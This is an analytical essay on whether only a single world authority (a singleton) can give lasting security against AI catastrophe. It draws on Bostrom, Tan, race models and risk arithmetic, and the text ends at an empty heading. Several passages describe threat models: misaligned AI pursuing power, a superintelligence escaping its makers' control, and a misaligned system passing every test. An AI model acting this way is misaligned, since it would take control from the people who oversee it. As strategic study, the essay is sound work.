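# Whether only a singleton can provide durable security against AI catastrophe

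## What a singleton is and what durable security requires

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at its highest level. The term is used in the study of humanity's long-run future, mostly in arguments about advanced artificial intelligence. States, companies and perhaps AI systems may soon be able to cause an irreversible catastrophe, and there is no authority above them to prevent it. Some writers conclude that only a singleton could keep the world safe permanently. Others think that several independent powers could do so by deterring one another, building defences that attackers cannot beat, or checking that everyone keeps an agreement. Scientists and statesmen had much the same argument over the atomic bomb in 1945 and 1946, and several of today's positions on AI descend from theirs.

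### Bostrom's definition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, borrowed the word from set theory, where it means a set with only one member, to describe an order with a single agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It can also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Whether an agency is a singleton also depends on the boundaries of its domain. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach, while many singletons could coexist in a universe if they were too far apart to affect one another.

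Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a friendly superintelligence (an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) that nothing else could threaten or thwart. His oddest example is a moral code that instructs its followers to favour others who follow it. Once enough people accept the code and can monitor who complies, the holdouts have a selfish reason to join, and the code may spread to everyone. If it prescribes enough to coordinate behaviour across the world, Bostrom counts the result as a singleton, even without a ruler or an army. On this reading, according to the EA Forum's entry on the concept, humanity needs only to behave roughly like a coherent agent to form a singleton.

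A singleton need not be monolithic. It could include a great variety of people and groups with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants could set its goals by vote. It could also be a superintelligent machine that enforces only the few background conditions needed to guarantee security and otherwise interferes so little in daily life that people would hardly notice it. Bostrom warns against picturing a giant, rigid, meddlesome bureaucracy, since only some singletons would be like that. All singletons, however, can solve global coordination problems, which are situations, such as arms races, where everyone would do better if all held back but each party has a reason not to.

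### What could go wrong with AI

"AI catastrophe" covers human extinction, permanent loss of human control and destruction on a civilizational scale, whether the cause is an AI system, people using one or a conflict over one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorts the dangers into four categories.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists loss of control as the first danger and describes it as the default result of building superintelligence soon. An AI may not be aligned, meaning that it does not reliably pursue the goals its makers or humanity intend. The paper explains that training rewards a system for what it does and reveals little about why it does it. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training,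 and almost any goal is easier to reach with more power and resources. The second danger is misuse, in which malicious or careless people use AI to do catastrophic harm, for instance with biological weapons. The third is war between great powers. Rendall and colleagues expect AI to shorten the time for decisions in a crisis and to make the balance of power hard to judge, because AI capabilities can't be counted the way missiles can. Two sides might therefore each go to war expecting to win. The last danger is harmful lock-in, such as a stable global dictatorship, and in this case a singleton could itself be the catastrophe.

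Humanity could also lose control without a takeover. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world into a state that almost nobody would have chosen. In his historical example, farmers could feed larger populations than hunter-gatherers, so they tended to win fights over land, and over thousands of years the hunter-gatherers migrated, died out or took up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the foragers they displaced. Digital minds that copy themselves and compete for work could similarly drift away from anything their makers valued.

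An arrangement may protect well against one of these dangers and badly against another, so anyone who calls it "safe" has to say against which danger. Barnett and Scher rate several scenarios under their four headings. They consider misuse a low risk both in a world where states hold each other back by threatening sabotage and in one where the United States races to establish unilateral control over AI, but they rate the risk of war high in both. For the American project, they also rate the risks of loss of control and lock-in high. These are the judgements of two researchers who favour an international halt, and other analysts would rate the scenarios differently.

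### Decisive strategic advantage

Much of the argument depends on whether one actor could get so far ahead in AI that it could dominate all its rivals if it chose to. Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that this depends on the period, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve nothing now. Dominating rivals is also harder than destroying them. A nuclear power today can devastate its enemies, but it cannot rule them while they can still strike back. An AI system or a terrorist group could therefore cause a catastrophe without coming near a decisive advantage.

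AI might produce such a lead through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI research, the research yields better systems, and the front-runner's margin grows with each round. Rendall and colleagues report the fear that the winner could then locate a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. They also report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would frustrate even a superintelligence, and that other analysts expect espionage to wipe out any lead quickly. The question remains unsettled, and no one can test it in advance.

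A party that holds the advantage may not use it to found a singleton. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years after 1945 and did not use them to take over the world. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, one reason Bostrom gives is that people are reluctant to bet everything they have on even odds of doubling it, and he argues that many such inhibitions would not apply to an artificial system. A state that did press its advantage might forcibly stop every other AI programme, but *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) questions whether such a state could remain internally stable. Rendall and colleagues observe that the ruler could instead be the superintelligence itself, if it escapes its makers' control.

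### Safe for a decade, or safe for good

Durable security is a state in which the total chance of catastrophe over all future time stays low. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". Ord separates the risk in the next few decades from the risk after that, as does *What is existential security*, a commentary on his work. The distinction matters because a risk that is small in every century can still be fatal in the end. At a steady 1% per century, humanity would last only about 100 centuries on average. Ord's standard allows some risk, but the yearly risk has to keep falling or settle at a level so low that the total stays small even over an immense future.

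Barnett and Scher want governments to build the means to halt frontier AI development everywhere, and they think a halt carries less risk than the alternatives they consider. But they list as one of its drawbacks that it is "not a complete strategy". The halt would last until researchers had justified confidence that work could safely resume, which might take decades, and something else would have to provide safety after that. Ten years without a catastrophe under a halt, or under mutual threats, would therefore be encouraging about near-term risk but only weak evidence about later risk.

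Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, assumes that every AI project carries some risk of disaster, so the odds of survival keep shrinking until something ends the dangerous period. He finds four kinds of strategy that could plausibly end the danger rather than postpone it: international coordination, a sovereign AI that acts on its own authority, a project that uses AI to gain a decisive advantage, or a decisive advantage from some other technology. All but international coordination would normally leave one party dominant. Whether international coordination would do so too depends on how "singleton" is defined.

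A singleton's existence is not enough for durable security, because it might be a permanent tyranny or be careless about its own technology. Bostrom's threshold for how much capability a civilization needs to secure its future, reproduced in the reading guide *Superintelligence 8*, is for a *wise* singleton.

### Two versions of the claim

In a multipolar arrangement, two or more independent powers remain and none can overrule the rest. The strong form of the claim is that no such arrangement can be durably safe. The weak form is only that a singleton is more likely to be durably safe.

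The clearest statement of the strong form is Craig's *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, which argues that only an authoritative world state can permanently end the danger of nuclear war. Such a state would have to take all nuclear weapons and stop anyone from building more. Without that monopoly, it could not compel a nuclear-armed member to obey, and eventually the two would fight or the world government would collapse. *The future of human evolution* (Bostrom 2004) is more guarded. It says that "under certain conditions the only possible remedy" for destructive evolutionary competition would be a globally coordinated policy, but leaves open whether those conditions hold. The weak form appears in an online essay, *Singleton*, which says that a world government, "or at least greater global coordination", would reduce most of the largest risks, with stable tyranny as the major exception. The words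 "or at least" are a substantial concession, since many opponents of a world government propose greater coordination instead.

The strong and weak forms of the claim need different evidence. One multipolar arrangement that could plausibly keep the total risk low would be enough to refute the strong form. Assessing the weak form requires comparing a singleton with the alternatives, including the chance that the singleton turns bad and the danger of creating it. Someone could accept the strong form and still oppose any attempt to build a singleton because they think the attempt would probably start a war.

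Opponents propose alternatives to a singleton. Assadi identifies three conditions that could each, in principle, restrain destructive competition: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a defensive advantage so large that communities can ignore their competitors. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reject the Monopoly strategy, in which one project gains sole possession of advanced AI, and propose a "Multipolar Strategy" of deterrence, nonproliferation and containment modeled on the Cold War. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, contemporary liberal theorists mostly consider a global leviathan unnecessary for solving problems such as war.

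Bostrom's *singleton hypothesis* is the forecast that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton, which is different from both forms of the claim. Bostrom thinks the hypothesis is more likely true than not. He points to the historical progression from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. He also argues that technologies such as surveillance and reliable lie detection could continue this trend, though cryptography may work against centralized control. The forecast does not imply that anyone needs a singleton, since one could form and prove disastrous. The world could also need a singleton and never get one.

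### A trap in the definition

Suppose the major powers sign a treaty on AI that stops every dangerous project for a thousand years. A defender of the strong claim can answer that this is a singleton by Bostrom's broad definition, not a multipolar success, because the treaty has fended off every threat to itself, controls a major feature of the world and makes humanity act as one. But if every treaty that reliably works counts as a singleton, no possible history could be evidence against the claim, which then comes close to the tautology that safety requires an arrangement that keeps people safe.

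The online forecast *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* has this problem. It gives about 17% to a "unipolar" future, 25% to a "multipolar" one and 58% to existential catastrophe. Its "multipolar" futures include one in which the nuclear states jointly build a single superintelligence in one datacentre complex and let it shape the rest of history, and another in which a treaty enforced by AI systems prevents any nation from ever taking over a large fraction of the others. Bostrom's definition could cover both. If they were counted as unipolar, most of the good futures would be singletons, even though the predicted events would be the same.

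If "singleton" is defined narrowly, the claim that only a singleton can provide durable security could be false, because something less might be enough. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) recounts a long disagreement among theorists over whether to aim for softer "governance" or a full world state, and Craig plainly means a full state. He takes his model from Alexander Wendt, who requires a monopoly of force that the world's nations accept as legitimate, sovereign power to make and enforce law, and the capacity to act as a unit. The political theorist Daniel Deudney thinks something less would be enough for security against nuclear weapons, and proposes a decentralized federation in which states bind and restrain one another with no hierarchy above them. Craig replies that such a federation would amount to American dominance and that illiberal nuclear powers would refuse to join.

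Some of what people want from a singleton doesn't require one, even under the broad definition. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom suggests that some technology may by default devastate any civilization that reaches it, and he asks for a global capacity to resolve the gravest problems between states. That capacity could belong to one dominant superpower or to multilateral institutions, and it need not extend to anything else. A body that policed AI but had no say over taxes or borders would lack much of the control that Bostrom's 2005 definition requires.

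An arrangement is a singleton in the substantive sense if it meets three conditions. First, one body can make decisions that bind even the strongest member against its will. Second, that body can enforce its decisions without the member's help. Third, no member can in practice leave and reach the forbidden capability before anyone stops it, which matters more than whether members have a legal right to withdraw. An arrangement that fails any of these conditions is multipolar, however well it works. A drawback of this definition is that it excludes Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code, under which nobody in particular decides anything.

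| Arrangement | Who decides | Who enforces | Can members leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World state with a monopoly of force | One government | Its own forces | No |
| Superpower or AI that uses a decisive advantage | The dominant party | The dominant party | No |
| Treaty with AI enforcers | The signatories at first, perhaps the AI later | AI systems | Depends on the design |
| Ordinary arms-control treaty | Each state, within agreed terms | Each state | Usually, after giving notice |
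| Mutual threats of sabotage | Each state | Each state | There is nothing to leave |

The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, illustrates these questions. The United Nations Security Council would have decided by majority, with no veto, whether to act against a state with a secret atomic project, and Stalin could see that the majority would side with Washington. In practice, enforcement would have depended on the members' own armed forces, at a time when the United States alone had the bomb and would surrender nothing until inspections were complete. A state that tried to leave and build a weapon would have risked attack. Moscow would not accept these terms. Washington had already shelved a milder version for fear of Soviet cheating, and Craig quotes the American Joint Chiefs of Staff to the effect that even a "99% guarantee" against cheating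 was not good enough.

People who agree on all the facts also disagree about whether it should be possible to leave. Craig thinks an authority that no state can defy makes the solution permanent. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* opposes a global state because its authority "would be almost impossible to escape".

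## How small risks add up when many actors can cause a catastrophe

The argument that only a singleton can keep the world safe starts with the hazard rate, which is the chance of a catastrophe in a given year if none has happened yet. If the hazard rate is always 0.1%, the chance of surviving one year is 0.999, and the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.999 to the thousandth power, or about 37%. After 5,000 years it is less than 1%. Someone who lived under this risk for 80 years would have a 92% chance of never seeing the catastrophe, and might reasonably conclude that the world was safe.

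A world can be durably safe even if the yearly risk of catastrophe never reaches zero, as long as the risk keeps falling fast enough. If it starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each year, the chance of surviving for ever is about 90%, because all the future risks add up to only about 10%. If the same risk stops falling when it reaches 0.01% a year, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is about one in three. If the risk is instead 1% in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, the sum grows without limit and catastrophe is certain eventually. But the chance of surviving a million years is still 87%, so safety "for ever" may be a stricter standard than anyone needs.

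### One actor is enough

The hazard depends partly on how many people, firms, states and perhaps AI systems are able to cause the catastrophe. If N actors each have an independent chance p of causing it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a million actors each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year would be about 63%, and the chance of going three years without one would be about 5%. Halving the number of actors would lower the yearly risk only to 39%. Lowering it to 0.1% would require cutting either the number of capable actors to about 1,000 or each one's chance to about one in a billion. Nobody knows how many actors could cause an AI catastrophe or how likely each would be to do so.

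The formula assumes that the actors behave independently, and often they don't. Suppose that in nine years out of ten nobody would consider such an attack, but in the tenth, perhaps because of a war, each actor's chance rises to one in 100,000. The average chance per actor is still one in a million, but the yearly risk falls from 63% to about 10% because the attempts are concentrated in the bad years. Correlation increases the risk when safety depends on other AI systems containing one that goes wrong. The main danger then is that many go wrong at once, as copies of the same model might well do.

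According to a commenter in the EA Forum discussion *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a larger population is safer if extinction requires every group of people to perish and their chances are independent, but in more danger if extinction requires only one person who wants to cause it. The formula above describes only the second case.

### The unilateralist's curse

The actor who causes a disaster may mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty nations that could each cool the Earth by releasing sulfate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead. Even if all twenty want what is best for everyone, the most optimistic one decides for the rest. The term "unilateralist's curse" comes from the "winner's curse" in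 auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value.

In their model, each agent's estimate of a project's value is the true value plus a random error. Suppose the true value is −1, so the project is harmful, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent then has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the project beneficial. If four agents can each act alone, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, and with twenty agents it is 97%. A company's decision to publish the weights of a dangerous AI model has the same structure, since one company's decision is enough and nobody can recall them afterwards.

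Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies, few of which involve a single ruler. The agents could pool their evidence, demand a higher estimated value before acting alone, let one member decide, or take a vote. With the numbers above, five agents who can each act alone go wrong 58% of the time, one decision-maker goes wrong 16% of the time, and a majority vote of the five goes wrong about 3% of the time. On these numbers, a binding collective decision is safer than either a lone decision-maker or letting each agent act alone. American microbiologists made a similar collective decision in 1974, when they agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until a conference could settle the safety rules. They complied voluntarily, but a state that believes it is in an arms race might not.

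The curse also works in reverse when any one party can block an action, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can. A safety treaty that needs every major power's consent has this weakness.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may support unilateralists such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. But Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been too deferential, so that a push towards independent action did some good. In any case, the historical record is a poor guide to mistakes that would wipe out humanity, because it contains only mistakes that humanity survived.

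### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom considers what would happen if a new technology put mass destruction within almost everyone's reach. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, most of which have so far been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck, and it cannot uninvent a technology once it exists.

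His main example is "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. Suppose physicists in the 1930s had instead found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Secrecy would have failed, because other scientists would have made the same discovery. A ban on nuclear physics would have made people guess at the reason. No government could have confiscated all the glass, metal and batteries. Sooner or later hundreds of people would each have destroyed a city, out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what would happen.

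Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and there is no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when their vital security interests are at stake. There are also many actors with the usual human range of motives, most of them at least partly self-interested. A few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would mean over 8,000 people today.

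He defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. This threshold is far below extinction, and a world that crossed it could recover.

Bostrom suggests that changing enough minds to halve the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from something like easy nukes by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows in advance whether such a technology would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, and if one person could kill everyone, a single remaining attacker would be enough.

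### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom calls "easy nukes" a Type-1 vulnerability, in which destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can devastate civilization. How easy it has to be depends on how much damage each attack does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a germ that could kill billions, a single team could devastate civilization. An AI version would be a freely available model that could guide an ordinary person through making such a germ.

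In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating. The Cold War became more stable once both superpowers had submarines that could retaliate after a surprise attack. If those submarines had been easy to find, each side would have had a reason to strike first. Bostrom's AI example is a race to build superintelligence, in which the leading developer may have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone who will take greater risks.

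In Type 2b, a great many actors each do a little harm. Bostrom imagines a worse version of global warming, in which the planet heats up by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about three. He thinks a gain of less than 1% of their income might tempt half of humanity to contribute to such a disaster. With AI, millions of businesses might each hand over a few more decisions to machines to save money, until people no longer controlled anything important.

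Type 0 is an honest mistake. In 1954 American scientists expected their Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute to the explosion. Before the first atomic test, other scientists had calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and fortunately they were right. The AI equivalent would be a superintelligence that passes every test that a careful and united world can devise, and turns out to be misaligned. (Only the race to superintelligence is Bostrom's own AI example. The other three apply his definitions.)

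A singleton would help more with some of these dangers than with others. A body that could bind the great powers could stop them from racing or striking first, and it could make every state curb small harms that add up. Stopping lone attackers would also take very effective policing inside every country, which Bostrom thinks would require intensive surveillance. A singleton offers the least protection against honest mistakes, because its leaders could make the same mistakes as anyone else and might have no independent rival to point them out.

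Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he says it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false. He concludes that a *general* ability to survive black balls would require both mass surveillance and strong global governance. That counts in their favour, but other considerations might outweigh it, and Bostrom neither argues that the world should adopt them overall nor says much about their dangers. Even if the hypothesis is true, the world might not need a permanent singleton, because a vulnerability can close once someone invents an affordable defence.

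### Doubts about the urn

The economist Robin Hanson replied in a 2018 blog post, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he had not yet seen a data series showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who says that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who found that the lethality of weapons rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles are about equally lethal per dollar. Hanson also worries about basing policy on extreme scenarios, because in some of them governance causes the harm.

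This evidence predates today's AI systems, and the absence of a trend can't rule out a sudden discovery. Nielsen (2023) recalls in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said, speaking as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. Still, Hanson's challenge to anyone who treats the million-actor calculation as a forecast is fair.

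Nielsen uses the name "Friendly World Hypothesis" for the opposite view, that technology is extremely unlikely to make ruin nearly inevitable, even without stronger governance. One argument for it is that any easy route to disaster would already have occurred naturally. Nielsen answers that natural processes explore an enormous number of possibilities at random, whereas scientists search with understanding. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and deserts of magnesium sand, where nobody has ever seen a fire. Once its inhabitants knew enough chemistry to light one, it might burn across the whole surface. He has not done the detailed calculations, so the planet only illustrates how knowledge could create a danger that had never occurred by chance.

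Nielsen also points out that a technology's danger depends on what else exists. Fire, for example, is less dangerous to a society that has fire brigades and fire-resistant materials. In Bostrom's terms, a ball's colour may depend on which balls people have already drawn. Nielsen also doubts that anyone can test the hypothesis in the usual sense, because it concerns all possible future technologies.

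The urn also suggests that inventions arrive at random. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that engineers build new technologies step by step from existing ones, so it should be possible to map the technologies ahead and avoid the dangerous branches. Bostrom had partly anticipated this objection. He suggests that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour, and he recommends developing protective technologies before the dangerous ones.

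A map would carry its own risk. Nielsen recounts that the weapons designer Ted Taylor remarked in an interview on how simple a crude nuclear bomb would be, and that a physicist who read the interview then designed one. A map would also protect the world only if everyone avoided the dangerous branches, which is again a coordination problem.

Ćirković adds that totalitarian rule drives people into the apocalyptic residual, which is not a fixed group. A repressive singleton might therefore leave fewer people able to cause a catastrophe but make more of them want to. His main illustration is a character in the novel *The Three-Body Problem*, which is thin evidence. But in the many-actors formula, the total risk depends as much on each actor's chance of causing a catastrophe as on the number of actors.

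### Will the danger pass by itself?

A multipolar world might only need to survive a limited period of high risk. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of a "time of perils", a dangerous period that follows the invention of powerful technology, after which the survivors are fairly safe. *High risk, low reward*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, disputes the astronomical value often placed on reducing existential risk. In its model, a time of perils supports that value only if the period is short and the later risk very low. If the risk is 20% per century during that period, the chance of surviving two centuries is 64%, ten centuries 11%, and fifty centuries about one in 70,000.

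Thorstad is unconvinced by the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk, one of which is that humanity will grow wiser and more united. He replies that uniting the world's larger nations would make each of them care about at most about twenty times as many people, a factor far smaller than the reduction in risk that the optimists need. But this reply addresses only how much the nations care, whereas the main advantage people claim for a singleton is that it could stop others from causing a catastrophe, including those who don't care at all.

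Another reason comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. In the model, as people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and safety matters more, so they spend enough on safety to push the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the risks from AI and engineered germs come more from new technology than from consumption. The model also assumes that society divides its resources optimally, whereas each country would rather let the others pay for global safety. He adds that settling nearby planets would do little to stop a hostile superintelligence.

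In a footnote, however, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI could end the time of perils by putting civilization under the control of a single entity that can manage existential risks. That possibility is the argument for a singleton, so his paper weakens the hope that a multipolar world will outgrow the danger but leaves open whether a singleton would do better.

A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* lists reasons why the risk might approach zero, including cheap detection and sterilization of germs, aligned AI that blocks misaligned AI, and AI police that could enforce treaties for billions of years. At least the first of these would not require a singleton. Thorstad tells a different commenter that, in most models, humanity has a chance of lasting forever only if the risk keeps falling indefinitely, and quickly. He suggests an exponential decline or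 faster, though a hazard that fell with the inverse square of elapsed time would also keep the cumulative hazard finite.

Other comments point out that uncertainty about the hazard improves the odds of long survival. Suppose a multipolar world is equally likely to face a permanent hazard of 0.2% a year or none at all. The average is 0.1%, as in the first example above, but the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 57% rather than 37%. Anyone still alive by then would probably be in the world with no hazard.

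### The same arithmetic for a singleton

A singleton carries risks too, and much of that risk may come at the start. Suppose that forming one carries a 20% chance of disaster, through war, a failed AI project or tyranny, with no risk after that, while a plural world runs a steady risk of 0.3% a year. For about the first 74 years, the plural world is more likely to have avoided disaster. After that, the singleton is. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The table adds two variations.

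| Chance of having avoided disaster after | 50 years | 100 years | 200 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural world, steady 0.3% a year | 86% | 74% | 55% | 5% |
| Plural world, 0.3% at first, falling by 2% of itself each year | 91% | 88% | 86% | 86% |
| Singleton, 20% at the start, then no risk | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Singleton, 20% at the start, then 0.1% a year | 76% | 72% | 65% | 29% |

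If the singleton still has a 0.1% risk each year, it takes about 111 years to overtake the plural world with constant risk, and it eventually fails too. If the plural world's annual risk instead falls by 2% each year, neither singleton ever overtakes it. Over very long periods, the result depends mostly on whether each world's annual risk keeps falling.

Someone convinced that the world will eventually need a singleton may still have reason to wait. Under these assumptions, ten more years in the steady plural world carry about a 3% risk of catastrophe. The delay would be worth it if it reduced the risk that forming the singleton causes a catastrophe from 20% to less than about 17.5%.

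## How competition wears down safety and human control

In a world without a singleton, competition can raise the yearly risk of catastrophe even when every competitor wants safety. The risk could rise quickly if rivals skip precautions in a race to build the most powerful AI, or slowly if firms and states that hand their decisions to machines outgrow those that keep people in charge.

### The race to the precipice

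*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of AI races that later work still uses as a starting point. Each team has some skill at building AI and chooses how much care to take. Its score is its skill minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins. The more care the winner took, the more likely its AI is to be safe. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if any team causes a disaster, and something in between if a rival builds a safe AI, depending on how hostile the teams are to each other. The Nash equilibrium is the set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own level of care.

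Suppose that dropping all precautions helps a team in an AI race as much as going from the lowest skill level to the highest, and that each team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. If no team knows its own skill or anyone else's, two teams will each take half the possible care, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If each team instead thinks a rival's success would be half as bad as a disaster, the chance falls to zero with two teams and 60% with five.

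The race can become more dangerous when teams know each other's skill. If the two teams are fully hostile, this knowledge raises the risk from 50% to 67%, because a team with a narrow lead cuts precautions to protect it. Armstrong and colleagues recommend mergers and friendlier relations. A team with no rivals would have no reason to cut precautions, which is a simple version of the argument for a singleton. But in this example, two moderately hostile teams also take full precautions.

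### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter anyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker result. Two rivals are close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do all the cognitive work that people do. The first to deploy it is the leader and the other is the follower. AGI is worth V if it is aligned, which has probability π, and otherwise each side suffers a loss of D. Deployment costs I, and the follower receives a share S of the value. The leader can expect

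(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the follower can expect

SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Letting the rival go first gives no protection from the rival's mistakes. Each side therefore prefers to lead whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose the follower gains nothing, AGI has an even chance of being aligned, deployment costs 10 and each side loses 100 in a catastrophe. Leading beats following once AGI is worth more than 20, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only above 120. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If AGI is worth 100, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower expects to lose 50, so both rush to lead. Raising the loss from catastrophe to 1,000 leaves the lower threshold at 20 and moves the upper one to 1,020. Tan concludes that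 a limited AI disaster would not slow the race just by showing everyone how bad things could get. In Tan's view, it would also have to lead governments to change the payoffs.

Good intentions can make matters worse. Suppose one side thinks its own AGI has a 60% chance of being aligned and its rival's only 50%. With the original numbers, the chance to prevent the rival's mistake is worth another 10, which offsets the whole downside of deploying, so that side would go first even if AGI itself were worth nothing. Both sides may think this way, though at most one can be right that its own AGI is safer.

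The result depends on the winner taking nearly everything. In the example, guaranteeing the loser about 45% of the value eliminates the suicide region, and Tan suggests a treaty to share the proceeds. Tan also proposes a deposit that the leader forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. The ideal deposit is twice the loss each side would suffer in a catastrophe. Tan admits nobody could pay that if the catastrophe were global ruin, but a smaller deposit would still help.

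The calculation also rests on a less obvious but at least as important assumption that one side will deploy. If AGI is worth 100 and both sides wait, each gets zero, which is better than the leader's loss of 10. Anyone who deploys in the suicide region expects a loss, so a player who was sure that its rival would wait would wait too. Tan deliberately excludes this possibility because the model describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes that the other will continue. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a power that holds back can expect to survive, so its fear of war discourages it from striking first.

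### When restraint is stable

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model an earlier stage, when two countries are choosing between careful and accelerated development. In their model, exactly one country reaches AGI first. The two have equal chances if they make the same choice, but if only one accelerates, it is more likely to get there first. Acceleration by either country adds to the expected harm to both from misaligned AI, misuse and war.

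In the table below, reaching AGI first is worth 10 and coming second is worth nothing. A careful country has a 30% chance of beating one that accelerates. Each cell gives country A's expected payoff and then country B's.

| Choices | Expected cost of acceleration is 1 | Expected cost of acceleration is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| A careful, B accelerates | 2, 6 | 0, 4 |
| A accelerates, B careful | 6, 2 | 4, 0 |
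| Both accelerate | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |

At a cost of 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, although both would rather be careful together than race. At a cost of 3, a country that expects its rival to be careful does better by being careful too. This is a coordination game, in which it is stable for both to be careful or for both to accelerate. The game changes at a cost of 2, which is how much accelerating adds to a country's expected winnings.

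Joint acceleration remains stable however harmful a catastrophe would be. If its rival is accelerating, a country always gains 2 by accelerating too, because it suffers the harm from a catastrophe either way. That harm therefore cancels out of the decision, as it does in Tan's model. In both models, a country does better by racing when its rival is committed to racing, but the models differ on whether any country has to race in the first place.

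In the coordination game, each country's best choice depends on how much it trusts the other. When the cost is 3, a country should be careful only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to be careful. When the cost is 10, a 20% chance is enough. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, therefore call the race a "trust dilemma". They argue that the usual reason given for racing, the belief that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, also makes the race extremely dangerous for whoever joins it.

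Cooperation also gets harder as AGI comes to seem imminent. Abraham and colleagues extend their game over many rounds, in any of which AGI may arrive, and let both care and acceleration earn ordinary profits in the meantime. If each country in the prisoner's dilemma above sticks to one policy and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, joint care is stable as long as it earns a country about 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 1 more.

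### How bad catastrophe has to be

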